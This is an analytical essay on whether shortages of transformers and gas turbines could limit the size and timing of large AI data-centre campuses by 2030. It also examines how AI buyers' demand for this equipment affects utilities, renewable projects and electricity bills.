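The four campuses are a biased sample, however. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* notes that projects that have broken ground are more likely to be finished, because their developers have usually secured equipment, labour and money. Developers are still looking for power for about 600 GW of proposed American projects, compared with 183 GW for which they have signed agreements with utilities. If the shortage stops a 5 GW campus, the developer will most likely drop the project before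 clearing the land or design a 2 GW campus instead, and satellite images can't show either.

Judging by current plans, the largest site may grow more slowly over the next few years. If its power capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it will go from 1,246 megawatts to 5,000 megawatts around July 2028. But the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's list leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, and one of those could still turn out larger, since Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 megawatts in less than 16 months.

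Even if growth slows, equipment may not be the reason. At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 5 GW campus would cost $250 billion. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would rather scale up in steps and check the returns each time than commit such sums at once. It also estimated that every tenfold increase in computing lengthens a project by about a year, partly because larger projects need new power plants and chip factories.

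### When one missing part stops the whole site

A campus can have 99 percent of its equipment and still not run if all its power has to pass through the missing 1 percent. A custom-built transformer has no ready replacement. Comparing a campus's equipment needs with annual output can miss this problem.

The effect of one late transformer depends on how the campus is wired. At a power factor of 0.95, a 300 MVA transformer delivers 285 MW. Eighteen of them can carry 5 GW, so the campus could run at full power with eight of its 26 transformers still missing. It would have no reserve, and few operators would want to run $250 billion of equipment that way for long, but doing so for a few months might be better than leaving the chips off.

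The risk is much greater where the site connects to the transmission grid. At 500 kV, utilities often make up one large transformer from three separate units, one for each phase of the AC supply, and it needs all three to work. If the whole campus depends on that transformer, or on one breaker beside it, a single late delivery delays the whole campus. The delay could last two years, like the delay to a 500-megawatt connection that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe.

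Problems with power and cooling equipment took the Abilene campus offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. The outages lasted days because the shared equipment was already on site and could be repaired. The same kind of fault could be far more expensive if it meant waiting two years for a replacement transformer.

A developer can protect itself against one missing unit fairly cheaply by using identical transformers throughout the site, so that any spare fits any position, and by bringing power in through more than one substation. A spare costs little for a campus this size, but it has to go through the same queue as the other transformers, so the developer must order it with them, several years before it might be needed.

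### Depending on the utility's equipment

A developer can equip its own substation with new transformers and still have no power until the utility builds the lines and plants that supply it. Suppose Meta outbid Entergy for three transformers that Entergy needed at the far end of the line to Hyperion. The campus would open later, even though Meta's substation would be ready sooner.

Entergy needs a lot of grid equipment for Hyperion. For the expansion alone, it plans seven combined-cycle plants with more than 5.2 GW of capacity, about 240 miles of 500 kV lines, and batteries at three locations. One line already in progress will run about 144 miles from a new switching station in central Louisiana to a new substation in Richland Parish, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Select transmission projects*. Entergy Louisiana's *NELA Transmission Lines 500kV* describes another 500 kV substation and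 two lines of about 25 miles each in the same part of the state. Each of these projects needs breakers, and many need large transformers too.

Meta has dealt with this by paying its utility, Entergy, instead of bidding against it. As Glick explains, Meta pays the full cost of the substations and other facilities that serve only the campus. Entergy asked to spread the cost of another $546 million in transmission improvements across all its customers, arguing that they benefit too. Entergy can therefore use Meta's money to compete for equipment from manufacturers, and Meta has good reason to want it to succeed.

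This protects Meta from bidding against its own supplier, but other buyers can still outbid either company. If other developers buy the transformers that Entergy wants, Hyperion will be delayed. Glick notes that Entergy was forecasting a shortage of generating capacity from 2026 even without the data centre, so it also has to find equipment for the rest of its system.

Paying for the equipment also doesn't oblige a utility to finish by a set date. Construction Dive reports that a project with good land and fibre connections still stalls when the utility can't commit to a firm delivery date. A developer can press for penalties or supply the equipment itself, but utility crews still have to build the line.

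Generating power on site removes most of this dependence, but it is expensive. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of the company's data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, according to Cleanview. A typical building and its power equipment cost $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips. The chips cost more than either amount, so a developer in a hurry may still pay the difference.

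### Starting with part of the power

The best answer to both problems is to open the campus in stages, so the developer can earn money from the first chips before the last transformer arrives. All three of the largest operating campuses opened in stages. Abilene's first two buildings could start on the old substation while workers finished the 1 GW one, and New Carlisle was running seven buildings while Amazon built the next eleven.

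Opening a campus in phases can deliver much more computing early on. Suppose a developer plans five phases of 1 GW each and opens one every six months, starting in January 2029. When the fifth opens in January 2031, the first four will have run for 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, and together delivered as much computing as the finished campus would in a year. A developer that waited to open all five at once would have delivered none by then. If the transformers for the fifth phase arrive a year late, the other four-fifths of the campus keeps running in the meantime.

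Phasing works less well when all the buildings depend on the same equipment. If the only 500 kV line is late, the first gigawatt will be late too, unless the developer has another source of power, such as Abilene's turbines. Epoch AI also notes that a developer may want to learn from its first buildings before committing to later ones, so a problem with the first buildings would delay all the later ones too.

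Phasing also helps the largest training run less than it helps the developer's revenue. In the example, a run that begins in January 2030 can use only the three phases open by then, which total 3 GW, even though the campus will reach 5 GW a year later. The buildings may not even form one system, since some sites split their chips among several users or don't network every building together.

### When a shortage sets a date and when it sets a size

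A delay to the equipment for one phase therefore makes the campus reach its full size later and leaves it smaller than planned until then. The campus-cap claim is about size on a given date, so a delay alone can make it true. For a training run in 2030, the cap depends on which equipment can arrive before then and whether the developer can use substitutes for the rest.

Transformer supply is unlikely to limit the size of a 5 GW campus in 2030. If the developer ordered all 26 transformers in December 2026, they would arrive around May 2029 at the average wait, leaving some months for installation and testing. With a four-year wait, the upper figure quoted by PwC analysts, they would arrive at the end of 2030, too late to power the campus for most of that year. A developer can reduce that risk by spreading its order among several manufacturers, because the whole campus can run on the first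 18 transformers to arrive.

The supply of heavy-duty turbines could well limit the size of a single training campus. If neither a developer nor any supplier or utility it works with has a production slot, the developer will probably not get a new turbine before 2031, whatever it bids. Its campus in 2030 can then be only as large as the existing grid and smaller machines can power.

Hyperion may be the first campus that missing equipment caps. Substations for 1.8 GW should be ready long before the first phase, but the rest of the 5 GW depends mostly on the seven later gas plants. Louisiana's regulators had not yet approved them when Entergy announced the agreement in March 2026, and Entergy expects construction to continue until 2031. If Entergy already holds the turbine slots, much of that capacity could arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, the wait for turbines will keep the campus well below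 5 GW that year unless Meta finds another source of power. Meta may also change the plan for other reasons, since in September 2026 Epoch AI still saw no concrete evidence that it was building 5 GW at this site alone.

Smaller machines could fill much of the gap. A 5 GW campus needs 6 GW of capacity including spares, which about 170 aeroderivative turbines of 35 MW each would supply. That is more than eight months of GE Vernova's aeroderivative sales at its second-quarter 2026 rate. Cleanview reports that Vantage Data Centers has ordered more than 670 gas engines, with a combined output of 2.58 GW, for another Stargate campus in Texas. That is over two-fifths of the 6 GW.

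These machines can also arrive much sooner. Crusoe ordered ten turbines for Abilene in December 2024 and finished the site's 360-megawatt gas plant in January 2026, according to Cleanview's timeline. Waits have lengthened since Crusoe and others began buying such turbines in bulk. Cleanview is right that gas plants of this kind had little record at gigawatt scale, but that objection is weaker now that Colossus 2 has run close to a gigawatt of chips mainly on small turbines.

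A developer that wants 5 GW on one site in 2030 must therefore either find a utility or supplier that already holds turbine slots, or buy well over a hundred smaller machines and get permits to run them. Local opposition could stop the second option even after the machines have arrived.

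## Why one developer can win a bid that all of them cannot

A developer that wanted 6 GW of heavy-duty turbines for a single campus could probably still buy them from GE Vernova for 2031, if it paid enough. Three developers could not all do so, because their orders would total 18 GW and the company probably has less than 15 GW left to sell for that year.

The mistake here is to assume that a whole group can do together what each member can do alone, which economists call the fallacy of composition. One spectator at a football match sees better by standing up, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone sees any better.

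### An auction for 20 GW of turbines

Suppose a factory auctions 20 GW of turbine slots a year, about what GE Vernova builds. At the start, AI buyers hold a third of them, or 6.7 GW. Hyperscalers held about that share of GE Vernova's paid reservations in October 2025, according to Particle News. Utilities, power companies and other buyers hold the remaining 13.3 GW.

One developer then decides it needs another 2 GW. It only has to outbid the buyers who want their turbines least, such as a power company with a barely profitable project. The price rises a little and the developer gets its 2 GW, which leaves AI buyers with 8.7 GW in total and everyone else with 11.3 GW.

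Now suppose ten AI developers each want 2 GW, including what each already holds. Together they need every slot. They can get more slots by paying more until the last utility drops out, but after that a developer can only get another slot by taking it from another developer.

The price can then rise very quickly. Suppose every winner pays the highest losing bid, no utility will go above $1,500 per kilowatt (twice GE Vernova's late-2025 price), and AI developers will go up to $5,000, a little more than the year's profit they would make per kilowatt at the 30 percent margin used earlier. With ten developers, the highest losing bid comes from a utility, so the 20 GW sells for at most $30 billion. If an eleventh developer wants 2 GW, the highest losing bid comes from an AI company, and the bill for the same 20 GW rises to $100 billion, with one of the eleven still getting no turbines.

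Real manufacturers don't sell turbines this way, but the other ways of getting ahead have the same limit. If all ten developers order two years earlier, the queue starts two years earlier. If they all look for an energy company that already has turbines, as Microsoft did with Chevron, they soon run out of such companies. Smaller machines from other factories add to the supply of generators, but on-site plants need electrical equipment too, and RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds that supply-chain weaknesses can hold back on-site and off-grid projects as well as grid connections.

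The owner of the largest training campus is in a better position than AI developers as a group, because only one company has to get the equipment. But its most serious competitors are other AI developers, which lose about as much from a month's delay as it does. Being far richer than a utility doesn't help it outbid Google or Meta. To win equipment for a 6 GW site, a developer has to value its last gigawatt more than its rivals value their first.

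How much equipment AI buyers can take from other buyers also depends on their current market share. Data centres bought less than 2 percent of American electrical equipment in 2020, and Wood Mackenzie expects them to buy up to 40 percent by 2030, according to Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B, reshaping industry dynamics*. If supply is fixed, data centres with a 2 percent share could double their purchases by taking about one in 50 of the units that others buy, but with a 40 percent share they would have to take two in three.

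Supply can grow. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie expects data centres' spending on this equipment to rise from $20 billion to $65 billion. Much of that will pay for switchgear and small transformers built for data centres. But the forecast also has data-centre capacity rising from about 24 GW to 110 GW by 2030, which would be nearly 70 percent of the growth in American electricity demand. Buyers on that scale can't get most of the equipment they need by displacing other buyers.

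### A model of the national shortage

The most detailed public estimate of the total shortage comes from Yao and Dvorkin's model of the United States. It covers transformers, electric vehicle chargers, the converters and inverters that connect wind, solar and batteries to the grid, and the uninterruptible power supplies that keep servers running when the grid falters. It doesn't cover turbines or switchgear.

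The model first works out how much equipment the country needs each year. It is a stock-and-flow model, which treats all the equipment installed in one year as a group that ages together:

*equipment needed this year = equipment for new growth + replacements for older equipment that fails this year*

The model uses a separate failure curve for each type of equipment. These curves imply that half of all transformers last at least 46 years and half of uninterruptible power supplies fail within nine. To estimate the equipment needed for growth, the model multiplies new gigawatts by fixed ratios. Power passes through several transformers on its way to customers, so a gigawatt of generation needs 5.67 GVA of them: 1.1 GVA at the plant, 2.25 on the transmission grid and 2.32 on local networks. A gigawatt of data centres adds 1.25 GVA of its own transformers and 1.37 GVA of uninterruptible power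 supplies.

Yao and Dvorkin ran two main cases. In the baseline, electricity demand grows by 1.8 percent a year and 33 million electric vehicles are on the road by 2030. All the data centres now under construction open by then, along with 75 percent of those in advanced planning and 10 percent of those in early planning. In the high-growth case, demand grows by 2.8 percent a year, 42 million electric vehicles are on the road, and every data centre in advanced planning opens, along with 30 percent of those in early planning.

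The second half of the model estimates how much equipment manufacturers can supply. Manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin estimate it from the materials available. They collected the bill of materials for each type of equipment. For example, 1 GVA of ordinary transformers contains about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper. They then used a database of trade between industries and countries to estimate how much of each material goes into electrical machinery, and assigned 4.6 percent of that amount to grid equipment, based on grid equipment's share of American manufacturing. In the model, manufacturers can build only as much equipment as those materials allow.

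It finds no shortage in 2025 or 2026. Copper runs short in 2027, when 7.1 percent of the equipment needed in the baseline goes unbuilt. By 2030 the shortfall is much larger:

| Case, in 2030 | All equipment: shortfall | All equipment: share unmet | Grid transformers: share unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120.3 GVA | 16.0% | About zero |
| High growth | 269.6 GVA | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth, equipment wears out sooner | 274.1 GVA | 28.6% | 12.6% |
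| High growth, trade disruption | 342.6 GVA | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| High growth, existing transformers carry more | 193.9 GVA | 22.3% | 5.0% |

The trade case cuts materials from less predictable trading partners by 70 percent. In the last case, utilities adjust each transformer's limit to its operating conditions instead of using one fixed rating, so the country needs 10 percent fewer new transformers. That removes most of the transformer shortage but does little to ease shortages of converters, inverters or chargers.

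Dvorkin's baseline has no real shortage of grid transformers even in 2030, because the gaps in wind, solar, data-centre and vehicle equipment account for the whole 120.3 GVA. Yet he told Trapnell that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 "even without the most aggressive power demand growth". He may well be right, since the model leaves out limits on factories.

The high-growth case may also be too low for AI. In that case, data centres and vehicle chargers together need about 62 GVA of equipment in 2030. That would be enough for about 24 GW of data centres if none of it went to chargers, but SemiAnalysis expects developers to build 84 GW that year.

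### Data centres at the back of the model's queue

When materials run short, the model first builds as many complete sets as it can, with every type of equipment in proportion. It then uses the leftover materials for grid transformers, then for solar, wind and battery equipment, and finally for data centres and vehicle chargers. No other type of equipment can get ahead of grid transformers.

This order largely determines which buyers face shortages. Under high growth in 2030, 67.1 percent of the need for data-centre and charging equipment goes unmet, compared with 14.5 percent for grid transformers. Yao and Dvorkin say that the order is an assumption and that it partly explains why transformer shortages appear so late. If AI buyers outbid everyone in a real market, the order would be nearly reversed. The model is therefore useful for estimating the size of the shortage, but not for predicting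 which buyers would win.

In the press, Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, and Trapnell nonetheless report the split as a finding, writing that data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the shortage. The closest figure in the study is the 67.1 percent, which is the share of need that goes unmet in a group combining data centres and vehicle chargers. That group accounts for only about 15 percent of the total shortfall. Data centres also increase the need for power plants and grid transformers, so their full contribution must be larger, but the study doesn't estimate it.

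The model's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of supplying data centres first. In the baseline, data centres are short of 4.7 GVA of transformers and 13.2 GVA of uninterruptible power supplies in 2030. Data-centre transformers contain about four times as much copper per GVA as ordinary ones. Making up both shortfalls would take about 2,250 tons of copper, enough for 34 GVA of grid transformers, or about 6 percent of what the grid needs that year.

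That is a fairly small loss for the grid, but data centres would bear some of it. At 5.67 GVA per gigawatt, those 34 GVA could have connected about 6 GW of new power plants. AI developers as a group would have all the equipment for their own sites but less electricity to supply them.

### Copper is a poor measure of factory capacity

The main reason to doubt the model's timing is that it shows no shortage in years when buyers were already waiting more than two years for a transformer. Solar Builder's *Less than meets the eye* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that American supply would fall 30 percent short of demand for power transformers in 2025, and 10 percent short for distribution transformers. If the model is right that manufacturers had enough copper that year, something else was limiting their output.

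Large transformers take a long time to deliver partly because each one requires custom work. Moving a finished unit can also cause delays, since it sometimes takes one of only about ten suitable railcars in the country, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. Specialised parts also limit supply. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report quoted waits of three to five years for a component of the tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage ratio. One missing component can delay a transformer even when its copper and steel have been at the factory for months.

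Copper is probably less of a limit than it is in the model. At 66 tons per GVA, a 300 MVA transformer contains about 20 tons. If copper costs $10,000 a ton, that comes to $200,000, or 2 percent of the price of a $10 million transformer. Paying double for copper would add only another $200,000, so a manufacturer should be able to outbid most other users of the metal. It can't in the model, because grid equipment gets a fixed share of copper regardless of price. When Yao and Dvorkin raised that share from 4.15 to 4.99 percent, its range from 2012 to 2021, the high-growth shortfall fell from 36.7 to 21.4 percent.

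Some of the study's numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the high-growth case, the country makes 631.5 GVA of grid transformers in 2030, which would take nearly 42,000 tons of copper at the stated 66 tons per GVA. But the study's figure for copper used in all grid equipment that year is 9,200 tons. The two quantities may have different definitions. The baseline's total need for equipment also almost doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, the same year the shortage begins. That looks more like a change in the input data than a change in utilities' plans.

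Yao and Dvorkin describe their results as indicators for different scenarios, not forecasts. The true shortage could be larger, because having the metal doesn't guarantee that a factory can use it, or smaller, because high prices encourage manufacturers to expand and buyers to find substitutes. The model is good evidence that planners should count this equipment, but the 16 and 28.5 percent figures deserve much less confidence.

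### Turbines for the whole United States

AI developers as a group are far from being able to end the turbine shortage by paying more. *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* (Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers) gives Wood Mackenzie's 2025 estimate that about 10 GW of the world's turbine production goes to the United States each year. Wood Mackenzie was also tracking 64 GW of capacity that 14 large American utilities had committed to. If all of that came from new gas plants, it would take more than six years of the US turbine supply.

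The 64 GW won't all come from new gas plants, and utilities will build it over several years, so comparing it with the annual American turbine supply of 10 GW doesn't directly measure a shortage. That supply can also grow, because American buyers can attract turbines that would have gone abroad, as long as they suit a 60-hertz grid. Still, five developers wanting 2 GW each would need all 10 GW, leaving no turbines for utilities that year.

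Seiple and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that AI developers will always beat utilities to equipment. They argue that regulated utilities can secure equipment that independent power developers can't, because manufacturers trust a buyer that recovers its costs from customers. That advantage matters less against a hyperscaler, which can pay from its own cash. Contractors that build gas plants are also in short supply. They are taking bookings through 2031, so even if ten developers all got turbines, they would then be bidding for the same construction crews.

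### Did shortages stop half of 2026's data centres?

If the national shortage were as bad as these totals suggest, many data centres should already be running late. The widely repeated claim that up to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled is broader than the finding it came from.

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 large data centres around the world. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity was unlikely to open before the end of the year. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes the firm as saying, cautiously, that "it wouldn't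 be surprising" if that much slipped, given that 26 percent of expected capacity had slipped in 2025.

The estimate was of delays worldwide, and Sightline Climate had counted only nine cancelled projects, according to Latitude Media. In April, Bloomberg used the firm's data in an article about the United States. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* summarises that article as saying that nearly half of projects might be "delayed or cancelled". TechSpot then attributed that claim to Sightline Climate's analysts. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited the estimate to a firm called Currence, but it does not independently confirm the estimate because it gives the same figures (777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction).

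Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, think the number is badly wrong. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites. They also argue that lists of announcements include many projects that were never going to open in 2026. The Data City project in Texas, for instance, was due to open 300 MW that year, but satellite images showed no sign of work. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1 percent for data centres that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other companies build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. But its explanation of the gap is convincing, because a transformer shortage can't be what delayed a project that was only ever announced.

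Even on Sightline Climate's figures, more data center capacity would open in 2026 than in 2025, which fits the slowdown claim. If half of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 GW would still open, compared with the record of nearly 6 GW that Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports for 2025.

The delays also seem to be worst among smaller and newer companies, according to a Sightline Climate analyst who spoke to Latitude Media. Inexperience is one reason, but Knuhtsen and colleagues add that manufacturers now allocate equipment largely through prepayments, which shut out buyers with less capital. A rich AI developer may therefore be displacing poorer data-centre builders as often as utilities.

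Data center cancellations have become more common since the spring. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they doubled, with an estimated $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1.3 GW if the estimate includes chips, at Nvidia's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, or about 6 GW if it covers only buildings and power equipment. Either way, the cancellations may not free many production slots, because most of the cancelled projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined had never ordered equipment.

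### How much new factories will add

Buyers as a group can get more equipment only if factories make more, and manufacturers have become much more willing to expand. In October 2025, GE Vernova saw no reason to exceed 20 GW of turbines a year, Utility Dive reported. It later set a target of 24 GW by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. By July 2026 it was planning for 30 GW in 2030, according to the energy training company EUCI. Prices and deposits rose over the same months, so the money buyers spent outbidding one another probably helped pay for the expansion.

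If output rises steadily between those targets, GE Vernova will build about 23 GW more by the end of 2030 than it would at 20 GW a year. Customers have already claimed most of that extra capacity. Turbines shipped late in 2030 also can't generate power until crews finish building their plants.

Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are also raising production and that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market. But some expansion reduces the capacity to make other scarce equipment. Siemens Energy is converting one of its gas turbine factories to make large transformers, according to Seiple and colleagues. Manufacturers hesitate to expand further because they want at least 20 years of steady demand before they invest heavily. GE Vernova's Scott Strazik said in July that he couldn't yet tell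 when customers would sign up for 2032.

New transformer factories will open sooner, but some will make units too small for the largest campuses. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. A year later it announced a $528 million plant in Mississippi that will start production in 2029. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the Mississippi plant will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA for voltages up to 230 kV. A 5 GW campus would need about 50 of the largest, instead of 26 units of 300 MVA, and none of them could connect directly to 500 kV lines like those Entergy is building for Hyperion. The plant will be more useful for solar farms and ordinary substations. It could still help AI developers if utilities buy their mid-sized units there and free up capacity at other factories. But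 new assembly lines won't help much if all the manufacturers are waiting for the same tap-changer parts.

Imports have grown faster than domestic production can. The United States bought fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data that Digital Watch cites. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan. These imports add to American supply without taking a production slot from an American utility, but new tariffs or security rules could cut them off.

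More production would make the auction much less harsh for other buyers. A factory that built 30 GW a year could sell ten AI developers 2 GW each and still have 10 GW for everyone else, not much less than the 13.3 GW they started with. But GE Vernova won't reach that rate until 2030, and by then ten developers may want much more than 2 GW each.

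## What utilities and renewable projects lose, and the rules that protect them

Until factories expand, a transformer or turbine that goes to an AI campus is often one another buyer wanted. That buyer's project may then finish late, cost more or never go ahead. These outcomes count as displacement only if they would not have happened without the AI buyer's purchase.

That condition is hard to check, because utilities have several other reasons to buy more equipment. Foley & Lardner cites a July 2026 review by CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, which attributes the current wave of utility spending to growing demand, ageing equipment, protection against extreme weather and modernisation. Data centres account for only part of the growth in demand.

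### Later deliveries

Proving that AI buyers delayed a utility's project requires knowing who took the earlier production slots and whether the utility would otherwise have got one. Manufacturers don't publish their delivery schedules, but GE Vernova's order book allows a rough estimate of the delay for turbines. In July 2026, data centres accounted for about 23 GW of the 116 GW under contract, which the company would need about 14 months to build at 20 GW a year. Without those orders, a new buyer would still have faced a queue of more than four and a half years.

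The true effect could be larger, because some turbines that utilities have ordered will also serve data centres, or smaller, because utilities would have bought some of the 23 GW themselves to supply the same campuses. AI has probably added a year or two to a wait that would have been very long anyway.

AI's effect on transformer waits is harder to find. The typical wait had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, before the biggest data-centre orders arrived. In the first half of 2026, data centres ordered electrical equipment from GE Vernova about eight times as fast as in the first nine months of 2025. If such orders were the main cause of the delays, the wait should have jumped again, but no such jump appears in Wood Mackenzie's figures. Rising imports may have hidden part of the effect, and much of what data centres bought was medium-voltage gear rather than large transformers.

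Ageing equipment doesn't seem to be the main cause of the coming shortage. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, making equipment wear out sooner raises the 2030 shortfall under high demand growth by less than 2 percent, while moving from baseline to high growth more than doubles it. But the extra growth includes electric vehicles and other new demand, so the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect.

Wind and solar farms face their longest queue for step-up transformers, and much of that queue is other wind and solar farms. Tax law probably lengthened the queue. Under a law passed in July 2025, a wind or solar project had to start construction by 4 July 2026 to avoid a much tighter deadline for the federal tax credit. Factory work on a project's own step-up transformer can count as starting construction, so many developers had a reason unrelated to data centres to order one early.

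Accounts of individual delays are often vague. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, describes finished transmission lines and substations that stand idle because their transformers have no clear delivery date. He runs a company that makes steel structures for such projects, so he is in a position to know, but he doesn't name any sites or say who got the transformers instead. In one of the clearer accounts, the delayed project was a data centre, whose 500-megawatt connection a utility postponed by two years for lack of equipment.

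A utility that has to wait for new transformers keeps its old ones running. Yury Dvorkin told Trapnell that transformers fail more often past their service life and wear out sooner when demand grows fast, and that parts and repairs cost more in a tight market. A late delivery may therefore lead to longer power cuts for customers years after the utility lost its place in the queue.

### Higher prices

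Power-transformer prices rose about 77 percent from 2019 to mid-2025, or 10 percent a year, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by Foley & Lardner. The US consumer price index rose about 26 percent over the same period, so transformers became roughly 40 percent more expensive after inflation. CoBank also found that prices of key utility components had risen faster than consumer and producer prices since 2020. The overall producer price index rose 6.5 percent in the year to May 2026, but it covers the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to the price of any one kind of equipment.

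The early price increases don't fit the idea that AI buyers caused most of the rise, because their demand should have raised prices fastest for the equipment they buy, and only once they were buying a lot of it. Utilities' spending on line transformers, the small units that serve homes and shops, rose 23 percent in 2023 to $7.5 billion, which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributed partly to supply-chain and manufacturing limits across the power industry. Materials also contributed, since transformer cores need a special grade of steel that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes.

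The case for blaming AI is stronger for turbines, because their largest price increases came later. The increase reported in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) is real and matches GE Vernova's own forecast for 2026. But prices would have risen without data centres, though probably by less, because other buyers hold four-fifths of the queue and their orders alone would have filled the company's factories for years.

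A utility that pays a higher price for equipment recovers it from customers. If turbine equipment for a 1 GW gas plant rises from $600 to $900 per kilowatt before the utility signs a contract, a utility with a million customers would charge each of them about $31 more in the first year, regardless of how much of the increase AI caused. This estimate uses the return and plant life assumed earlier.

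### Cancelled projects

There is no well-known case of a project that had its site, permits, grid connection and money, and failed only because an AI company took its equipment. Such a case would be the best proof that AI buyers caused a cancellation.

The closest example of a power company losing equipment to AI developers is Engie, which withdrew two gas plants totalling about 930 megawatts from a Texas state loan programme in February 2025. It cited difficulty getting equipment, among other factors. Equipment shortages can therefore help stop a gas plant in the state where AI developers are building fastest. But Engie might not have got its turbines even without competition from AI developers, since power companies around the world were ordering them at the same time.

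Small public utilities were cancelling projects before the AI boom. In a 2022 survey, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, members of the American Public Power Association reported deferring or cancelling about one in five infrastructure projects because of supply problems.

A late transformer can make a solar farm miss a tax deadline, which can lead to its cancellation. A project that starts construction in December 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to get the federal credit. If its developer orders a step-up transformer when construction starts and delivery takes the 2025 average of about two and three-quarter years, it will arrive around September 2029. On a $260 million solar farm, a 30 percent credit is worth $78 million, which could easily determine whether the project goes ahead.

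The same figures show that AI developers aren't the only buyers who would pay a lot for faster delivery. A solar developer that stands to lose $78 million could pay several times the normal price for a $5 million transformer and still come out ahead, if it could find one to buy.

Small utilities have less money to bid with. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that the first transformers will go to whoever pays the highest premium, and asked whether that would be "a mom-and-pop utility or a big data center corporation". The worry is reasonable because small municipal and cooperative utilities buy few large transformers and often have to follow public purchasing rules. But Dvorkin gave no example of a utility that had lost a transformer to a higher bidder.

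### What reaches customers' bills

Dvorkin told Trapnell that the premium utilities pay to outbid data-centre developers becomes part of the cost of delivering power, and that "in the end it shows up on electricity bills". He added that customers pay twice, because power plants also need transformers, so electricity becomes more expensive to generate as well as to deliver.

He is right about the direction, but the direct effect on bills is probably small. In 2023, American utilities spent $7.5 billion on line transformers and $6.1 billion on equipment for local substations. If AI demand made all of this equipment 20 percent more expensive, utilities would pay an extra $2.7 billion a year. That would add about $260 million to customers' bills in the first year, assuming a 7 percent return and a 40-year equipment life. Americans use about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so a typical household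 would pay about 70 cents more that year. After ten years of buying at the higher price, the extra cost would be about $6 a year. This estimate leaves out high-voltage equipment, but even several times that amount would be a small part of recent bill increases.

Dunlop cites EIA figures that put the average residential price at 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour for January to August 2026, up from 17.03 cents a year earlier. The increase adds about $122 a year for a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours. He attributes it to scarce equipment. But a literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, finds that average prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that differed by region and went beyond growth in demand.

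AI's effect on electricity bills is clearest in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *How Data Centers, Copper Thieves, and Pipeline Physics Are Converging*, the December 2025 auction reached its maximum allowed price of $333.44 per megawatt-day, up from $28.92 three auctions earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 40 percent of the $16.4 billion total cost, or about $6.6 billion, to forecasts of data-centre demand. That is nearly $100 for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

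Customers pay this money to have power plants available, not for transformers, but scarce equipment helps explain why they pay so much. The auction fell more than 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. A high price is supposed to attract new plants, but a developer that orders a heavy-duty turbine in response may not receive it until 2031. Existing plants can collect the high price in the meantime. The turbine shortage therefore probably costs PJM's customers much more through these auctions than through the price of turbines.

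The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure also notes that a data centre with a long power contract signed before the increase kept its old price, while a household served by an Ohio cooperative pays the new one. AI demand can therefore raise costs for a cooperative's customers even if their utility never bids for a transformer.

### Equipment that data centres would have needed anyway

Large utilities have begun to use early purchases of transformers and switchgear as a competitive advantage, according to Power Magazine. The magazine also reports that some companies in the market deny there is any real shortage. That is hard to accept when average waits are over two years, though buyers who reserved early may well see little sign of a shortage.

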